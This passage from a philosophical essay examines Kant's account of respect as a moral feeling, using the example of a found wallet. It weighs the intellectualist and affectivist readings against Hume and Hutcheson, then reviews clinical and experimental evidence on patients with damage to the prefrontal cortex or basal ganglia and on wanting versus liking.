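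| Fear | The prospect of harm | The thing that threatens | Yes, if nothing threatens |
| Sympathy or benevolence | Human nature and temperament | Another person's happiness | Yes, towards a given person |
| Respect | Recognition of the moral law | The law | No |

Fear is the easiest motive to rule out in the finder's case, since nobody saw her pick up the wallet. Sympathy is harder to rule out, because it can be just as unselfish as respect. The most useful comparison is with Hutcheson's benevolence, a desire for other people's happiness for its own sake. Walschots points out that benevolence still aims at pleasure, though someone else's, and that for Hutcheson human nature fixes this aim in advance. Kant's moral desire aims at acting in a certain way, and people acquire it by recognising that they ought to act that way. Suppose the finder learns that the owner has replaced everything in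 the wallet and forgotten about it. Benevolence would now give her hardly any motive to return it, but respect would motivate her as strongly as before.

Kant sometimes overstates the contrast. He says that defenders of a moral sense reduce everything to a desire for one's own happiness, because on their view people do good for the pleasure of having done it. But as Kolomý notes, Hutcheson developed his theory to oppose the idea that virtue is selfish. The differences in source and object do not depend on Kant's charge.

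The claim that nobody can lack respect is the strongest of the three. Kant says that when he meets an ordinary man with a more upright character than his own, his spirit bows "whether I want it or whether I do not", and that even "the boldest evildoer" feels respect. The passenger who keeps the cash and feels no guilt would therefore feel respect and act against it. Kant has an argument for part of this. Anyone who has inclinations and recognises a law that overrides them will find the inclinations frustrated, and it is reasonable to think that frustration is unpleasant. But the driver who slows down for the police feels that frustration too. To show that the passenger feels respect, Kant needs to show that he also feels humbled, and the law might well override a person's wish without his ever having thought that the wish gave him a right to anything.

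### Why nobody has a duty to acquire moral feeling

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant lists four "predispositions" that make human beings able to respond to duty through feeling: moral feeling, conscience, love of human beings, and respect. He argues that there can be no duty to acquire moral feeling. People can have a duty to acquire something only if they can be aware of being under an obligation, and they need moral feeling to be aware of the constraint that an obligation places on them. Anyone who could have a duty to acquire moral feeling would therefore already have some. Kant calls a person without any "morally dead". He makes the same point about respect, and elsewhere he says that people do have a duty to cultivate moral feeling.

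Kant had earlier identified moral feeling with respect, so it is odd that he now lists them separately. Kolomý argues that they are the same feeling, and that Kant gives respect its own entry to explain self-respect, which is respect for the law in oneself. The main difficulty with this reading is that Kant here defines moral feeling as a susceptibility to pleasure when one's actions agree with duty and displeasure when they don't. In the *Critique*, respect is both painful and uplifting, whether or not the person goes on to do her duty. To keep Kant consistent across twelve years of writing, Kolomý has to set aside Kant's own definition, which he attributes to loose wording left over from the British moral-sense tradition.

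Kant also seems to be arguing in a circle. In the earlier works, people feel respect because they are aware of the law, but later they are aware of being obligated because they have the feeling. Pinzan's *The Feeling of Respect and Morality for the Finite Rational Being* avoids the circle by separating two kinds of awareness. The finder could first grasp the law as a principle of reason, as she might a principle of geometry. She then becomes aware, through respect, of the law's authority over her other motives, including her wish for the money.

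This breaks the circle, but it gives feeling a part in moral knowledge, and Kant says that moral feeling "yields no knowledge". Pinzan replies that a feeling, such as the pleasure of wine, can make people aware of how an object stands to them without informing them about the object. That fits Kant's definition of pleasure well. Another way out is to deny that the awareness and the feeling occur in sequence. Kant writes in the *Metaphysics of Morals* that respect for the law is "identical with consciousness of one's duty", and Walschots takes him to mean that recognising the law's authority and feeling respect are two aspects of a single state. But if they are one state, it is harder to say that the recognition causes the feeling, as Kant does when he calls respect an effect of the law.

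### Does a rational cause make it a different kind of state?

Suppose a drug could give the finder exactly the mixture of discomfort and uplift that Kant describes, while she was not thinking about duty. Kant could not call this respect, because it would have the wrong cause, but it would still be a feeling and would feel the same. Similarly, we call a burn sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a lamp can redden skin in the same way and a doctor might not be able to tell the difference.

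Kant's texts mostly support treating respect as something people feel. He says that an "intellectual feeling" would be a contradiction, because the capacity to feel belongs to people's sensible nature even when reason causes the feeling. He also says that people could not feel respect without the ordinary feelings that underlie their inclinations, and that respect plays the same role in relation to desire as pleasure does, "but from different sources". So when he calls respect different from all other feelings, he is describing its source and its object.

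Some of Kant's interpreters would say that the drugged passenger lacks more than the right cause. Pinzan discusses Janelle DeWitt's view that feelings, for Kant, are evaluative judgements that move people to act. If respect is a judgement, it is easy to see how reason could produce it, since people reason from one judgement to another. But Kant denies that respect serves to appraise actions, and he calls it "something merely subjective" and not a judgement about an object. Alix Cohen holds instead that feelings appraise things only by being pleasant or painful, and that people have to interpret a feeling afterwards to know what it is about. On her view, the drugged passenger and the finder might differ very little until they reflected. Pinzan takes a position between these two. He thinks a feeling combines an awareness of how something relates to the person with a pleasant or painful quality.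 The drugged passenger would have the quality without the awareness.

Pinzan's view seems the best of the three, because it explains how respect can be *for* the law without making respect a judgement. Respect is still a feeling on this view, but its rational cause affects what it is about and whether it responds to the finder's reasons. If she discovered that the wallet was her own, her respect would no longer give her a motive to hand it over, whereas the effects of a drug would continue until it wore off.

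In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant explains respect by a natural predisposition to feel moved by the thought of a duty, much as Hume explained desire by an original instinct to pursue pleasure. Neither philosopher explains why people have these tendencies. A Humean could therefore still object that Kant's predisposition is just a passion for duty, and that reason only supplies the thought that triggers it. Kant's description of a "morally dead" person seems to confirm this, since such a person would lack only the predisposition.

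Kant can reply that the susceptibility has no aim of its own. The instinct Hume describes directs people towards pleasure whatever they believe, while moral feeling directs them only towards what they have already recognised by reason as their duty. This is a real difference, but it depends on Kant's claim that reason can discover duties, which Hume rejects.

The finder can't settle the matter by examining her feelings. Hume thought people mistake calm passions for reason. In the *Critique*, Kant attributes the opposite mistake to Epicurus, the ancient philosopher of pleasure, who noticed how virtuous people are moved but took an effect of reason on their feelings for an effect of the pleasure they expected from acting well. If the finder felt a slight tug when she read the name on the card, Hume would say that it came from a trained passion for honesty, which she mistakes for reason. Kant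 would say that reason produced the tug and that Hume is wrong to call it a passion.

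## In Kant's account, does the law move us or does the feeling?

Even if Kant is right that reason produced the finder's slight tug, the tug may have had no effect on what she did. She recognised that she ought to return the wallet, felt respect and set off, but this order doesn't show that the feeling helped to move her. On the intellectualist reading of Kant, recognising the law is enough to move her, and the feeling is a by-product. On the affectivist reading, recognising the law moves her only through the feeling.

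The two sides agree about a good deal. As Walschots (2024) points out in *Incentives of the Mind*, hardly anyone disputes that Kant thought people must feel respect when they are aware of the law. In a passage Ware quotes, Richard McCarty, a leading affectivist, accepts that moral motivation may begin with an intellectual recognition of the law. But if the finder's feelings temporarily went numb, an intellectualist should expect her to return the wallet anyway, while an affectivist should expect her not to.

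### The case for the law

The best-known intellectualist is Andrews Reath, and Henry Allison defends a similar view. As Radhakrishnan (2023) explains in *Feeling and Moral Motivation in Kant*, both divide respect into an intellectual side and an affective side. On their view, only the intellectual side, the recognition that the law has supreme authority, is the incentive. The affective side is what people feel when the law checks their inclinations, which happens after they have been motivated. If the finder feels stung at losing the money, the sting is part of what being moved is like for her, but it doesn't explain why she was moved.

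Kant often writes as if the law itself moves us. He says that the law determines the will "immediately", and in the *Groundwork* that respect "signifies merely consciousness of the subordination of my will to a law". In the *Critique of Practical Reason* he sometimes calls the law itself the incentive, and he says that respect is not the incentive *to* morality but "morality itself subjectively considered as an incentive". An intellectualist can take this last remark to mean that nothing comes between the law and the action. On this reading, acting from respect is just acting on the law, seen from the agent's own point of view.

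Kant writes that the law strikes down self-conceit and removes resistance, which makes moral motivation sound like a contest of strength between feelings. Reath replies that these phrases occur in discussions that are mainly about authority, about which of a person's claims ought to count. On this reading, the law rejects the claims of self-conceit as a judge would, rather than overpowering them. Ware rejects Reath's conclusion but agrees with him on this point, because legal and political metaphors dominate the chapter.

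Intellectualists also worry about freedom. If the finder returns the wallet because her respect happens to be stronger than her wish for the money, she seems to have nothing left to decide.

When intellectualists say that recognising the law is sufficient, they can mean that it needs no help from a feeling, not that we always act on it. The passenger who keeps the cash therefore need not refute them, even though Kant thinks that he recognises the law too. On this reading, he had everything he needed to return the wallet and chose not to.

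### The case for the feeling

Affectivists can also quote Kant. He calls respect "the sole and also the undoubted moral incentive" and says it serves "only as an incentive" for making the law one's maxim, or personal policy. Ware points to a passage where Kant says the law is an incentive because it produces "a feeling conducive to the influence of the law upon the will". Ware asks why Kant would say this if recognising the law were enough to move us. It's a good question, because a feeling that was only a by-product would not help the law influence the will.

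Ware also objects that Reath considers only the painful side of respect, when the uplifting side looks much more like a motive. His other objection is that, by the time Kant discusses respect, he thinks he has already shown that the law can determine the will and only has to explain how it becomes an incentive for beings who also have inclinations. Although the quotations are harder for him to explain, Reath can answer this last objection, since he thinks the chapter's purpose is to describe the effects of moral awareness, and an effect need not be a motive.

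The remark about "morality itself" is the intellectualists' best textual evidence, but Sargentis (2012), in *Moral Motivation in Kant*, interprets it in an affectivist way. Kant has just rejected the moral-sense philosophers' view that people have a prior feeling "attuned to morality". According to Sargentis, Kant is repeating this denial when he says that respect is not the incentive to morality. On this reading, the law produces the feeling of respect and then moves people by means of it, so no prior feeling draws them to morality.

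Sargentis therefore divides moral motivation into two phases. First, the law checks the finder's self-love and self-conceit, which produces respect. Respect then moves her to return the wallet. Kant uses "incentive" for the law in the first phase and for the feeling in the second, which explains why each side can find sentences that seem to settle the matter. This is the better reading of the disputed remark because it also makes sense of what Kant says the feeling is for.

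Sargentis concludes that Kant is an *externalist* about motivation, someone who thinks that a moral judgement needs some further state in order to motivate. Most commentators, including Nagel, count Kant as an internalist, who thinks that the judgement motivates by itself. But Nagel defines internalism as the view that moral truths *guarantee* a motive, and on Sargentis's account anyone who recognises the law is bound to feel respect, so the judgement guarantees a motive even though it isn't one itself. Whether this counts as internalism depends on whether the judgement has to be a motive or only guarantee one, and affectivists can leave the label open.

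Affectivists disagree about how the feeling works. McCarty thinks that respect competes with other feelings, and that their relative strength determines what people choose. Ware replies that this describes the finder from the outside. As she looks at the card, she is asking what she should do, not comparing two pressures, and Kant wants to know how the answer could matter to her. Ware agrees with McCarty that recognition alone is not enough, but he locates the motive in the self-respect the finder feels when she realises she can act independently of her wish for the money.

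Patrick Frierson tries to keep both points of view. To a psychologist, the finder's action has causes like any other event, including respect, while the finder herself sees it as a free choice she makes for reasons. Radhakrishnan reports that Frierson thinks Reath is right about the finder's point of view but wrong to treat it as the only one.

Jeanine Grenberg gives feeling a larger part than any of them. She thinks paying attention to what they feel when duty conflicts with their happiness is how people learn that the law binds them. Frierson objects that the feeling does nothing to justify the law's authority. He even says the rest of Kant's philosophy would be unaffected if Kant had never written the chapter on incentives. An affectivist can accept this objection, since a feeling may be needed to move people even if it isn't needed to show that they have a duty.

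### What Kant told his students

Students' notes from Kant's lectures provide much of the evidence that turned scholars towards affectivism. In notes on metaphysics from 1782–83, Kant says that cognition comes before pleasure and pleasure before desire, and that "that which gives me no pleasure, I also do not want". Frierson argues that Kant thinks all human action, and not just drinking wine, follows this pattern:

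cognition → feeling → desire → action

If he is right, affectivists can argue that moral action, being human action, must also go through a feeling. In the notes, Kant applies the point to morality directly. He says that reason gives laws to the will, but that people "cannot be determined by mere representations of reason", and reason must also give them incentives.

Walschots warns that students wrote these notes, and that Kant may often be explaining Baumgarten's textbook rather than his own view. The second doubt is weaker here than usual, because Baumgarten did not place a separate faculty of feeling between cognition and desire. Kant also corrects him in the same lectures, saying that the word "pleasure" suits only the satisfaction of the senses, and that the understanding is often dissatisfied with what satisfies the senses best.

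This correction helps with another difficulty. In the *Critique*, Kant says that respect is a feeling of neither pleasure nor pain. If people want only what gives them pleasure, it is not obvious how respect could make them want anything. Walschots answers that Kant sometimes speaks more broadly of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and that respect can lead to desire through these.

The date of the lectures is more of a problem, because Kant gave them before he published his theory of respect. In a footnote to the *Critique*, six years later, which Ware quotes, Kant says that his definition of pleasure leaves open whether pleasure must always come before desire or sometimes follows once something else has determined the desire. An intellectualist can say that Kant was leaving room for moral action as an exception. Against this, Walschots cites passages from the *Metaphysics of Morals* and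 the *Anthropology*, both from the late 1790s, that suggest Kant kept to the general order of pleasure before desire. So the lectures support affectivism, but Kant's general psychology can't settle the question without the passages about respect.

### An incentive that doesn't force

Walschots is an affectivist, but he thinks many affectivists have confused feeling with desire. Lewis White Beck, for example, took an incentive to be a kind of want, and Jens Timmermann calls respect a "motivating desire". Kant separates feeling from desire, and he also uses "desire" more narrowly than people do now. Someone who would like to do something but makes no move to do it has only what Kant calls a wish. The passenger who keeps the cash therefore has no desire, in Kant's sense, to return it. Since Kant thinks the passenger does feel respect, respect can't be a desire.

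Walschots argues in *Incentives of the Mind* that respect is instead what Baumgarten called an "impelling cause" of desire. An ordinary efficient cause makes its effect inevitable, as when one billiard ball hits another, but an impelling cause only counts in favour of a desire. In Baumgarten's description, a person deliberates by counting the goods and evils on either side, weighing them, and then preferring one side. The finder might count the cash on one side, and the owner's gratitude and her own good name on the other. No single item forces her choice, but Baumgarten thinks the total does, because people always choose what seems best to them on the whole.

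Kant makes two changes to this picture. For Baumgarten the impelling causes are cognitions, while for Kant they are feelings. And Kant denies that even the total settles what a person does. He writes in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that no incentive can determine a free choice unless the person has "incorporated it into his maxim". Applied to the finder, the account has these steps:

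1. She is aware that she ought to return the wallet. Kant thinks that she can't help this.
2. She feels respect, and she can't help this either.
3. She chooses whether to act on that feeling. If she does, she has a desire to return the wallet.
4. She returns it, unless something prevents her.

Walschots argues that the choice must come at the third step because Kant leaves no room for it anywhere else. If everyone is aware of the law, this awareness always produces respect, and respect always produces a desire, then everyone would do their duty. But Kant thinks that even a hardened scoundrel, who does not do his duty, knows what he ought to do.

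This is a good answer to the intellectualists' worry about freedom, since a feeling can encourage someone to act without determining her choice. It also explains how Kant can call both the law and respect incentives. The law is the objective ground of the action, a reason that holds for every rational being, while respect is the subjective ground, the state that leads a particular person to desire the action.

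The account has a weak point in its treatment of choice. If the finder is free to act on her respect or not, an intellectualist may ask why she couldn't choose in direct response to the law, without the feeling. Kant says that human beings have "a need to be impelled to activity" because their inclinations stand in the way. Without respect, only the cash would tempt her to act. This need is plausible, but it is hard to see how Kant could know that all human beings have it. Walschots also admits that Kant never explicitly says that respect impels in Baumgarten's sense. The evidence for this interpretation is that Kant borrowed Baumgarten's vocabulary and that it leaves room for freedom where Kant needs it.

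### Attempts to avoid the choice

Walschots reports that most scholars now accept affectivism, though J. R. Lockhart defended the intellectualist reading in 2017. Some think the debate rests on a mistake. One chapter of Tizzard's *Sense-Dependent Rationalism* (2017) is subtitled "Transcending the Intellectualist/Affectivist Framework". Her general approach is to treat reason and sensibility as form and matter. On this view, reason already shapes what people feel, rather than being applied afterwards to a raw feeling. If so, it makes little sense to ask which of the two moves us.

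If recognition and feeling are related in this way, we can't remove the finder's respect without changing her recognition of the law, and the comparison with numb feelings would describe an impossible case. This reply is attractive, but it implies that people who lose the capacity for moral feeling should also stop recognizing what they ought to do. We could check whether they do. If some of them still recognized it, recognition and feeling would be separable.

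Kant claims to know a priori, that is, without relying on experience, that the law must produce respect. Radhakrishnan thinks Frierson and Grenberg lose sight of this, because Frierson treats respect as a matter for empirical psychology and Grenberg treats it as something people find by attending to their experience. Radhakrishnan proposes that Kant introduced moral feeling to answer a doubt about whether a law of pure reason could move finite beings at all. On this view, the feeling is both the incentive to act morally and a condition of there being any morality for human beings, so it is part of Kant's justification of the law. Reath and Allison deny that it has this role.

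This gives feeling a larger role than most affectivists would, and it is hard to reconcile with Kant's statement that the feeling is "certainly not for grounding the objective moral law itself". Radhakrishnan would have to say that respect helps to show only that the law can apply to human beings, not why it is valid. That position is coherent, but it still makes the feeling part of what moves people. It therefore implies, as affectivists hold, that the finder needed her tug.

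### Does affectivism turn Kant into Hume?

If the finder needs a feeling in order to act, Kant may seem to have conceded Hume's point, and some commentators say he did. Walschots quotes A. T. Nuyen's claim that Kant "adopts" Hume's moral psychology, on which a passion motivates every action. Stephen Engstrom argues that because the law needs an effect on feeling to become practical, Kant is "in agreement" with Hume that reason is "perfectly inert".

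Engstrom is right that Kant and Hume can both accept that reason would move nobody if it had no effect on feeling. But Hume also thinks that reason can't produce the feeling by itself, and his conclusion that reason is inert depends on this claim. Kant rejects the claim and holds that reason by itself does produce the feeling.

Walschots replies to this line of thought by arguing that the desire behind moral action is different in kind from other desires. He grants that Kant and the British moralists both think moral action comes from a desire, but he calls this similarity trivial. His detailed comparison is with Hutcheson, because Kant discussed Hutcheson's ethics at some length, whereas Walschots found only two places where Kant refers directly to Hume's moral philosophy. It is therefore unclear how much of the comparison applies to Hume.

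Kant's most important difference from Hutcheson is that he holds that moral desire has its source in reason. For Hutcheson, every desire begins with something people sense, and they perceive even moral goodness through a moral sense. Hume agrees with Hutcheson that reason can't start a desire on its own, and neither of them draws Kant's firm line between feeling and desire.

Other contrasts between Hutcheson and Kant fit Hume less well. Hume's general appetite for good aims at pleasure, as Hutcheson's benevolence does, but his trained regard for honesty aims at acting in a certain way, as Kant's moral desire does. Hume is also between the two on whether people can acquire new ultimate ends. Hutcheson thinks they can't, while Kant thinks they can set such ends for themselves. Hume thinks education and convention can give people an end they weren't born with, though reasoning alone can't.

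Walschots's remaining contrast is about obligation. He argues that if people can act only on desires they already have, then every obligation is hypothetical, meaning it binds them only because they want something. Kant avoids this because the moral desire arises from the command. Hume's example of the ungrateful man makes the contrast less clear. The man has no gratitude but still has a duty to return the favour, so the duty doesn't depend on his having the usual motive. But it does depend on people's approval of gratitude, and Hume recognises no duties that would bind beings who approved of nothing.

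Affectivism therefore doesn't make Kant's view the same as Hume's, but some versions bring the two closer than others. McCarty's brings them closest, because on his account the strongest feeling determines what we do, and only its origin distinguishes respect from a strong calm passion. Walschots's account adds another difference, because respect only gives an incentive to the agent, who still has to choose to act on it. A Humean can object that this choice is as mysterious as reason's power to produce a feeling, but that objection is also evidence that Kant's account of choice differs from Hume's.

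| | Hume | Intellectualist Kant | Affectivist Kant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a feeling? | Yes, though often too faint to notice | Yes | Yes |
| What causes it? | Instinct, custom, or the prospect of pleasure or pain | Recognising the moral law | Recognising the moral law |
| Does it do motivational work? | Yes, it is the motive | No, recognising the law is enough | Yes, it leads from recognising the law to desire |
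| Could a rational human lack it? | Yes, some people have no regard for honesty | No | No |

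## What happens to action on reasons when feeling is damaged?

Experimenters can't temporarily numb a person's feelings without changing anything else about her, but tumours, strokes and poisoning sometimes damage people's emotional responses, or their drive to do anything at all, while leaving their intelligence largely intact. If such people can see that they ought to return a lost wallet and still return it, that supports the intellectualist reading of Kant, whereas if they see this but don't act, that supports Hume and the affectivists.

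### EVR

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, the comptroller of a home-building firm. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he was happily married with two children and a leader in his community. After surgeons removed a large tumour, he was left with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* reports that he then performed normally on cognitive tests, but he lost his social tact and went bankrupt, and his wife and friends left him. Eslinger and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy". They distinguished it from psychopathy because psychopaths never learn to behave acceptably, while EVR had behaved acceptably for most of his life.

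EVR's trouble wasn't specifically moral, since going bankrupt hurt him too. He seems to have lost some of what Hume called the general appetite for good, which leads people to save for retirement.

In a 1990 study, Damasio, Daniel Tranel and Hanna Damasio looked for what patients with this kind of damage lack. They showed the patients emotionally charged pictures and measured skin conductance, which rises when a person is aroused and sweats slightly. The patients did not respond to pictures with social meaning, though they still responded to simpler things such as a loud noise. Patients with this damage also report feeling less emotion than they used to.

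But patients with less emotion still have some. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of this brain region's functions, lists both emotional blunting and emotional lability among the effects of such damage. People with emotional lability, whose moods swing wildly, have plenty of feelings, even if they come at the wrong times. So these patients are at best a rough version of the finder without her feelings.

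### Do the patients believe what they say?

Adina Roskies used these patients to attack internalism, in the form of the claim that anyone who believes it is right to do something is motivated to do it. As May explains, this allows that a person who thinks she ought to help may lie to get out of it, as long as she has some motivation to help that something else outweighs. Only a person with no motivation at all would be a counterexample. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Roskies argues that internalists must either weaken their claim until it is no longer interesting or accept that it is false. Her argument from the patients runs roughly as follows:

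1. They reason normally about moral questions and give the same answers as other people.
2. They sincerely believe those answers.
3. The answers don't move them.
4. So a person can have a moral belief without being motivated by it.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi denied the second step. He argued that reasoning well about morality takes only conditional beliefs. You can see that if slavery is wrong then selling people is wrong, and have no view about whether slavery is wrong. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that nobody can reach the answer "yes, selling people is wrong" from conditionals alone. The patients also need a belief about slavery itself, and since they give the usual answers, they presumably have the usual beliefs.

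Cholbi also thought that the patients' behavior outweighs what they say. Roskies answers that this begs the question, because anyone who takes a patient's lack of motivation as proof that he lacks the belief already assumes that the belief would have motivated him.

His most original argument was that the patients are poor at reading other people's minds, and so may be wrong about their own. Roskies points out that they pass the standard test of whether a person understands that someone else can have a false belief. They do badly on a test about faux pas, where they have to work out how a remark would make somebody feel, but a person can be bad at that and still know that he thinks stealing is wrong.

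Roskies has the stronger argument in this exchange. She proposes that the damage disconnects moral thinking from the brain systems for emotion and motivation but leaves moral beliefs intact, much as damage to the hippocampus stops a patient from forming new memories but spares old ones. In healthy people, moral beliefs cause motivation, but only because of how the brain happens to be wired.

### Are the patients really unmoved?

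The third step is more vulnerable. Roskies notes several replies that Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine make for internalism in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. The patients may lack moral concepts, they may use moral words only to report what other people call right and wrong, or they may in fact be motivated. The first two replies are weak if patients keep the beliefs they had before the damage, as Roskies argues. The last is much stronger, because behaving badly doesn't show that a person had no motivation to behave well. EVR might have felt some pull towards keeping his commitments that was too weak to last the day.

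The tests also show only that patients can judge correctly when a psychologist puts a question to them. They behave badly elsewhere, when nobody is asking. Suppose EVR picks up the wallet on the train. He might agree, if you asked him, that people ought to return lost property, and yet never think "I ought to return this". He would then lack the judgement itself when it mattered. To refute the internalist, Roskies needs a patient who makes the judgement about his own situation and at that same moment has no motivation to act on it. Kennett and Fine are right that the evidence doesn't include such a patient.

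The same gap makes it hard to use EVR against the suggestion, from Tizzard's approach to Kant, that recognising the law and feeling respect can't occur separately. A Kantian could say that the patients still know what the rules are but have lost the awareness that a rule has authority over them now. They could answer a questionnaire correctly with or without that awareness.

This kind of damage does not make people worse at every decision. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making* reports a study of 16 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex on one side, one man with ventromedial damage on both sides, and 33 healthy people. As its title indicates, it links ventromedial damage to less biased, more rational decisions. If feelings can bias decisions, losing some of them might ruin a person's marriage and still improve his choices in an experiment.

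### People who stop starting things

Damage deeper in the brain can leave people able to act but hardly ever inclined to. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* describes a man who dives into his pool on a hot day, takes a couple of strokes, then stops and sinks to the bottom. He realises he is drowning and knows a few strong kicks would get him to the surface, but he can't quite bring himself to kick. When his daughter dives in to save him, the sight of her rouses him.

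Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, described three patients with a similar loss of drive after toxic damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help control action. The patients had normal intelligence and little or no trouble moving, and their inertia lifted when someone else stimulated them. Laplane and Dubois (2001) call the condition auto-activation deficit and say that patients typically describe their minds as empty when nothing outside is prompting them.

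Mr M's case is evidence that recognizing a reason may not be enough to move a person, since he didn't swim even though he had a very good reason to kick. But he was also "strangely unperturbed" by drowning, and Laplane and Dubois say that spontaneous emotion can fail in this condition along with spontaneous action. An affectivist can therefore say that he didn't swim because he wasn't frightened. The case doesn't show whether he lacked a feeling or something else.

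Adam, Leff and colleagues (2013), in *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions*, studied a similar patient in more detail. KD was a 41-year-old man who had suffered strokes in the globus pallidus, part of the basal ganglia, on both sides of the brain. He had been outgoing and a music enthusiast. After the strokes he lost his job and didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit, and when he moved flat he didn't set up his music system because he "couldn't be bothered". His IQ was normal. He didn't complain of low mood, and his scores on depression scales were outside the depressed range.

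In one experiment, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and had to move his eyes to a target as soon as it went green. The payment started at 150 pence and fell steeply with his reaction time *t* in milliseconds:

payment = 150 × e^(−*t*/100)

Someone who waits for green and takes 250 milliseconds to react gets about 12 pence. To earn much more, people have to start preparing the movement during amber and risk a 10 pence fine for going too soon. Healthy men of about KD's age responded early on 42% of trials, while KD did so on 8%. A dislike of risk might explain this, but it doesn't so easily explain his results on a second task, which had no fines. In that task, people earned money for quick eye movements to one side but not the other. Healthy people were quicker towards the rewarded side, but KD was quicker only after he took drugs that boost or imitate dopamine, a chemical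 messenger in the brain.

| | Time to look towards the paying side | Time to look towards the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy men | 206 ms | 219 ms |
| KD before treatment | 235 ms | 236 ms |
| KD an hour after one dose of levodopa | 211 ms | 238 ms |
| KD on ropinirole | 183 ms | 208 ms |

He spent four weeks without medication between the two drugs, and the difference between the two sides stopped being significant. This makes it unlikely that he had merely improved with practice. On ropinirole he also talked more, took more interest in his surroundings, and found a job.

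KD probably knew that he needed an income before he took the drug. If so, knowing it had not been enough to get him to look for work. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that recognising a reason is always enough to move a person. It needn't trouble an intellectualist about Kant, because needing an income is a reason of prudence, and Kant never claimed that such reasons can move people without the help of inclination. Adam and colleagues also did not test whether KD enjoyed winning less than other people did, so his feeling and his motivation may both have been impaired.

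### Squeezing for money

To see whether emotional response and effort can fail separately, experimenters need to measure both at the same time. Pessiglione and colleagues (2007) found a way to do this in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*. Volunteers squeezed a hand grip, and the harder they squeezed, the more of the money at stake they kept. Before each squeeze, they were shown a picture of the coin at stake, a pound or a penny, for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds, between other images that masked it. The volunteers reported seeing almost no coins at the two shorter durations, but they squeezed harder for the pound at all three.

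Skin conductance rose more for the pound at 100 and 50 milliseconds, but the researchers found no significant difference at 17 milliseconds. At 50 milliseconds, people's skin reacted to the value of a coin they couldn't report seeing, which is a good reason not to treat skin conductance as a measure of experience. They may have felt some excitement without knowing why, or they may have felt nothing. At 17 milliseconds, people tried harder for the pound without any detectable difference in skin conductance. The effect was small and the task simple, but it shows that a motive can influence behaviour when this measure of emotion doesn't detect it. It is therefore unsafe to infer from the flat skin responses of patients like EVR that nothing was moving them.

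Schmidt, d'Arc and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, then used the hand grip with thirteen patients who had auto-activation deficit after damage to the basal ganglia on both sides. The comparison group was thirteen people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. In one task, the experimenters told people how hard to squeeze. In the other, people could win different amounts of money depending on how hard they squeezed. The two groups did not differ in how they followed instructions or in their skin conductance responses to the money. But the people with Parkinson's squeezed harder when there was more to win, and the patients with auto-activation deficit did not.

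A formula from Pessiglione (2021), in *Computational fingerprinting*, a review of ways to measure motivation, helps to show what this rules out. He treats the value of squeezing with force *F*, as a share of a person's maximum, as the benefit minus the cost of the effort. Leaving out fatigue, that is:

V(*F*) = (1 + *k*ᵣ*R*)*F* − *k*꜀*F*/(1 − *F*)

Here *R* is the reward at stake, *k*ᵣ is how sensitive the person is to reward and *k*꜀ is how much effort costs them. The best force to choose works out as:

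*F* = 1 − √(*k*꜀/(1 + *k*ᵣ*R*))

Suppose that *k*꜀ is 0.25. For a stake worth almost nothing, a person should squeeze at half strength. If the stake rises until *k*ᵣ*R* is 3, they should squeeze at three-quarters strength. But if *k*ᵣ is zero, they should squeeze at half strength whatever the stake, which is the pattern Schmidt and colleagues found.

A low *k*ᵣ could mean that the patients didn't care about the money, or that they did care but caring no longer affected how hard they tried. Their skin conductance favours the second explanation, since it responded to the stakes about as much as the comparison group's did. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the damage disconnects action from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

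As far as this method can measure, then, the patients seem to have had the emotional response without the motivation. But people with Parkinson's are often apathetic themselves, so a response like theirs may not be normal, and with only thirteen people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in skin conductance. If the patients did have a normal response, it wasn't sufficient for action. To show that it wasn't necessary either, we would need people who lacked the response and still tried harder for more money. The 17-millisecond trials come closer to that.

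The patients still squeezed as hard as the experimenters told them to, so they understood the task and were willing to comply. If the finder had this condition, she might leave the wallet on the seat, but take it to its owner at once if the guard asked her to. She would no longer be able to act on the thought that this matters without someone else prompting her.

*Why Don't You Try Harder?* reports a related finding in people with severe depression. They squeezed a handgrip harder when something had aroused their emotions, pleasant or unpleasant, but not when they could win more money. They felt they had tried harder for the larger sums, although they hadn't. Since emotion could still increase their effort, a general loss of feeling doesn't explain why the prospect of more money didn't.

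### "Wanting" and "liking"

Kent Berridge found in experiments on animals that wanting and liking can occur separately. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* he recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought wanting a reward and liking it necessarily went together. At the time, most researchers believed dopamine produced pleasure. Roy Wise, who proposed this, wrote that the brain translates dopamine signals into "pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'".

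To test the idea, researchers needed a measure of enjoyment that didn't depend on motivation. A rat that eats less may be enjoying its food less, or it may be less motivated to fetch it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes such a measure, called taste reactivity. The experimenter puts a taste directly into the animal's mouth and records how its face and mouth move. The animal doesn't have to seek the food or choose to swallow it.

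When researchers destroyed a rat's dopamine pathways, or blocked dopamine with drugs, its appetite for seeking food changed, but its reactions to the taste apparently didn't. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that rats with more dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, and rats with less work less, but neither change reliably alters how much they seem to like the taste. Berridge calls the motivation to get food "wanting" and the enjoyment of its taste "liking".

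Drug addiction had always fitted badly with the theory that dopamine causes pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that, on this theory, people whose dopamine systems had become more sensitive to a drug should enjoy it more and so need less of it, which isn't what happens to addicts.

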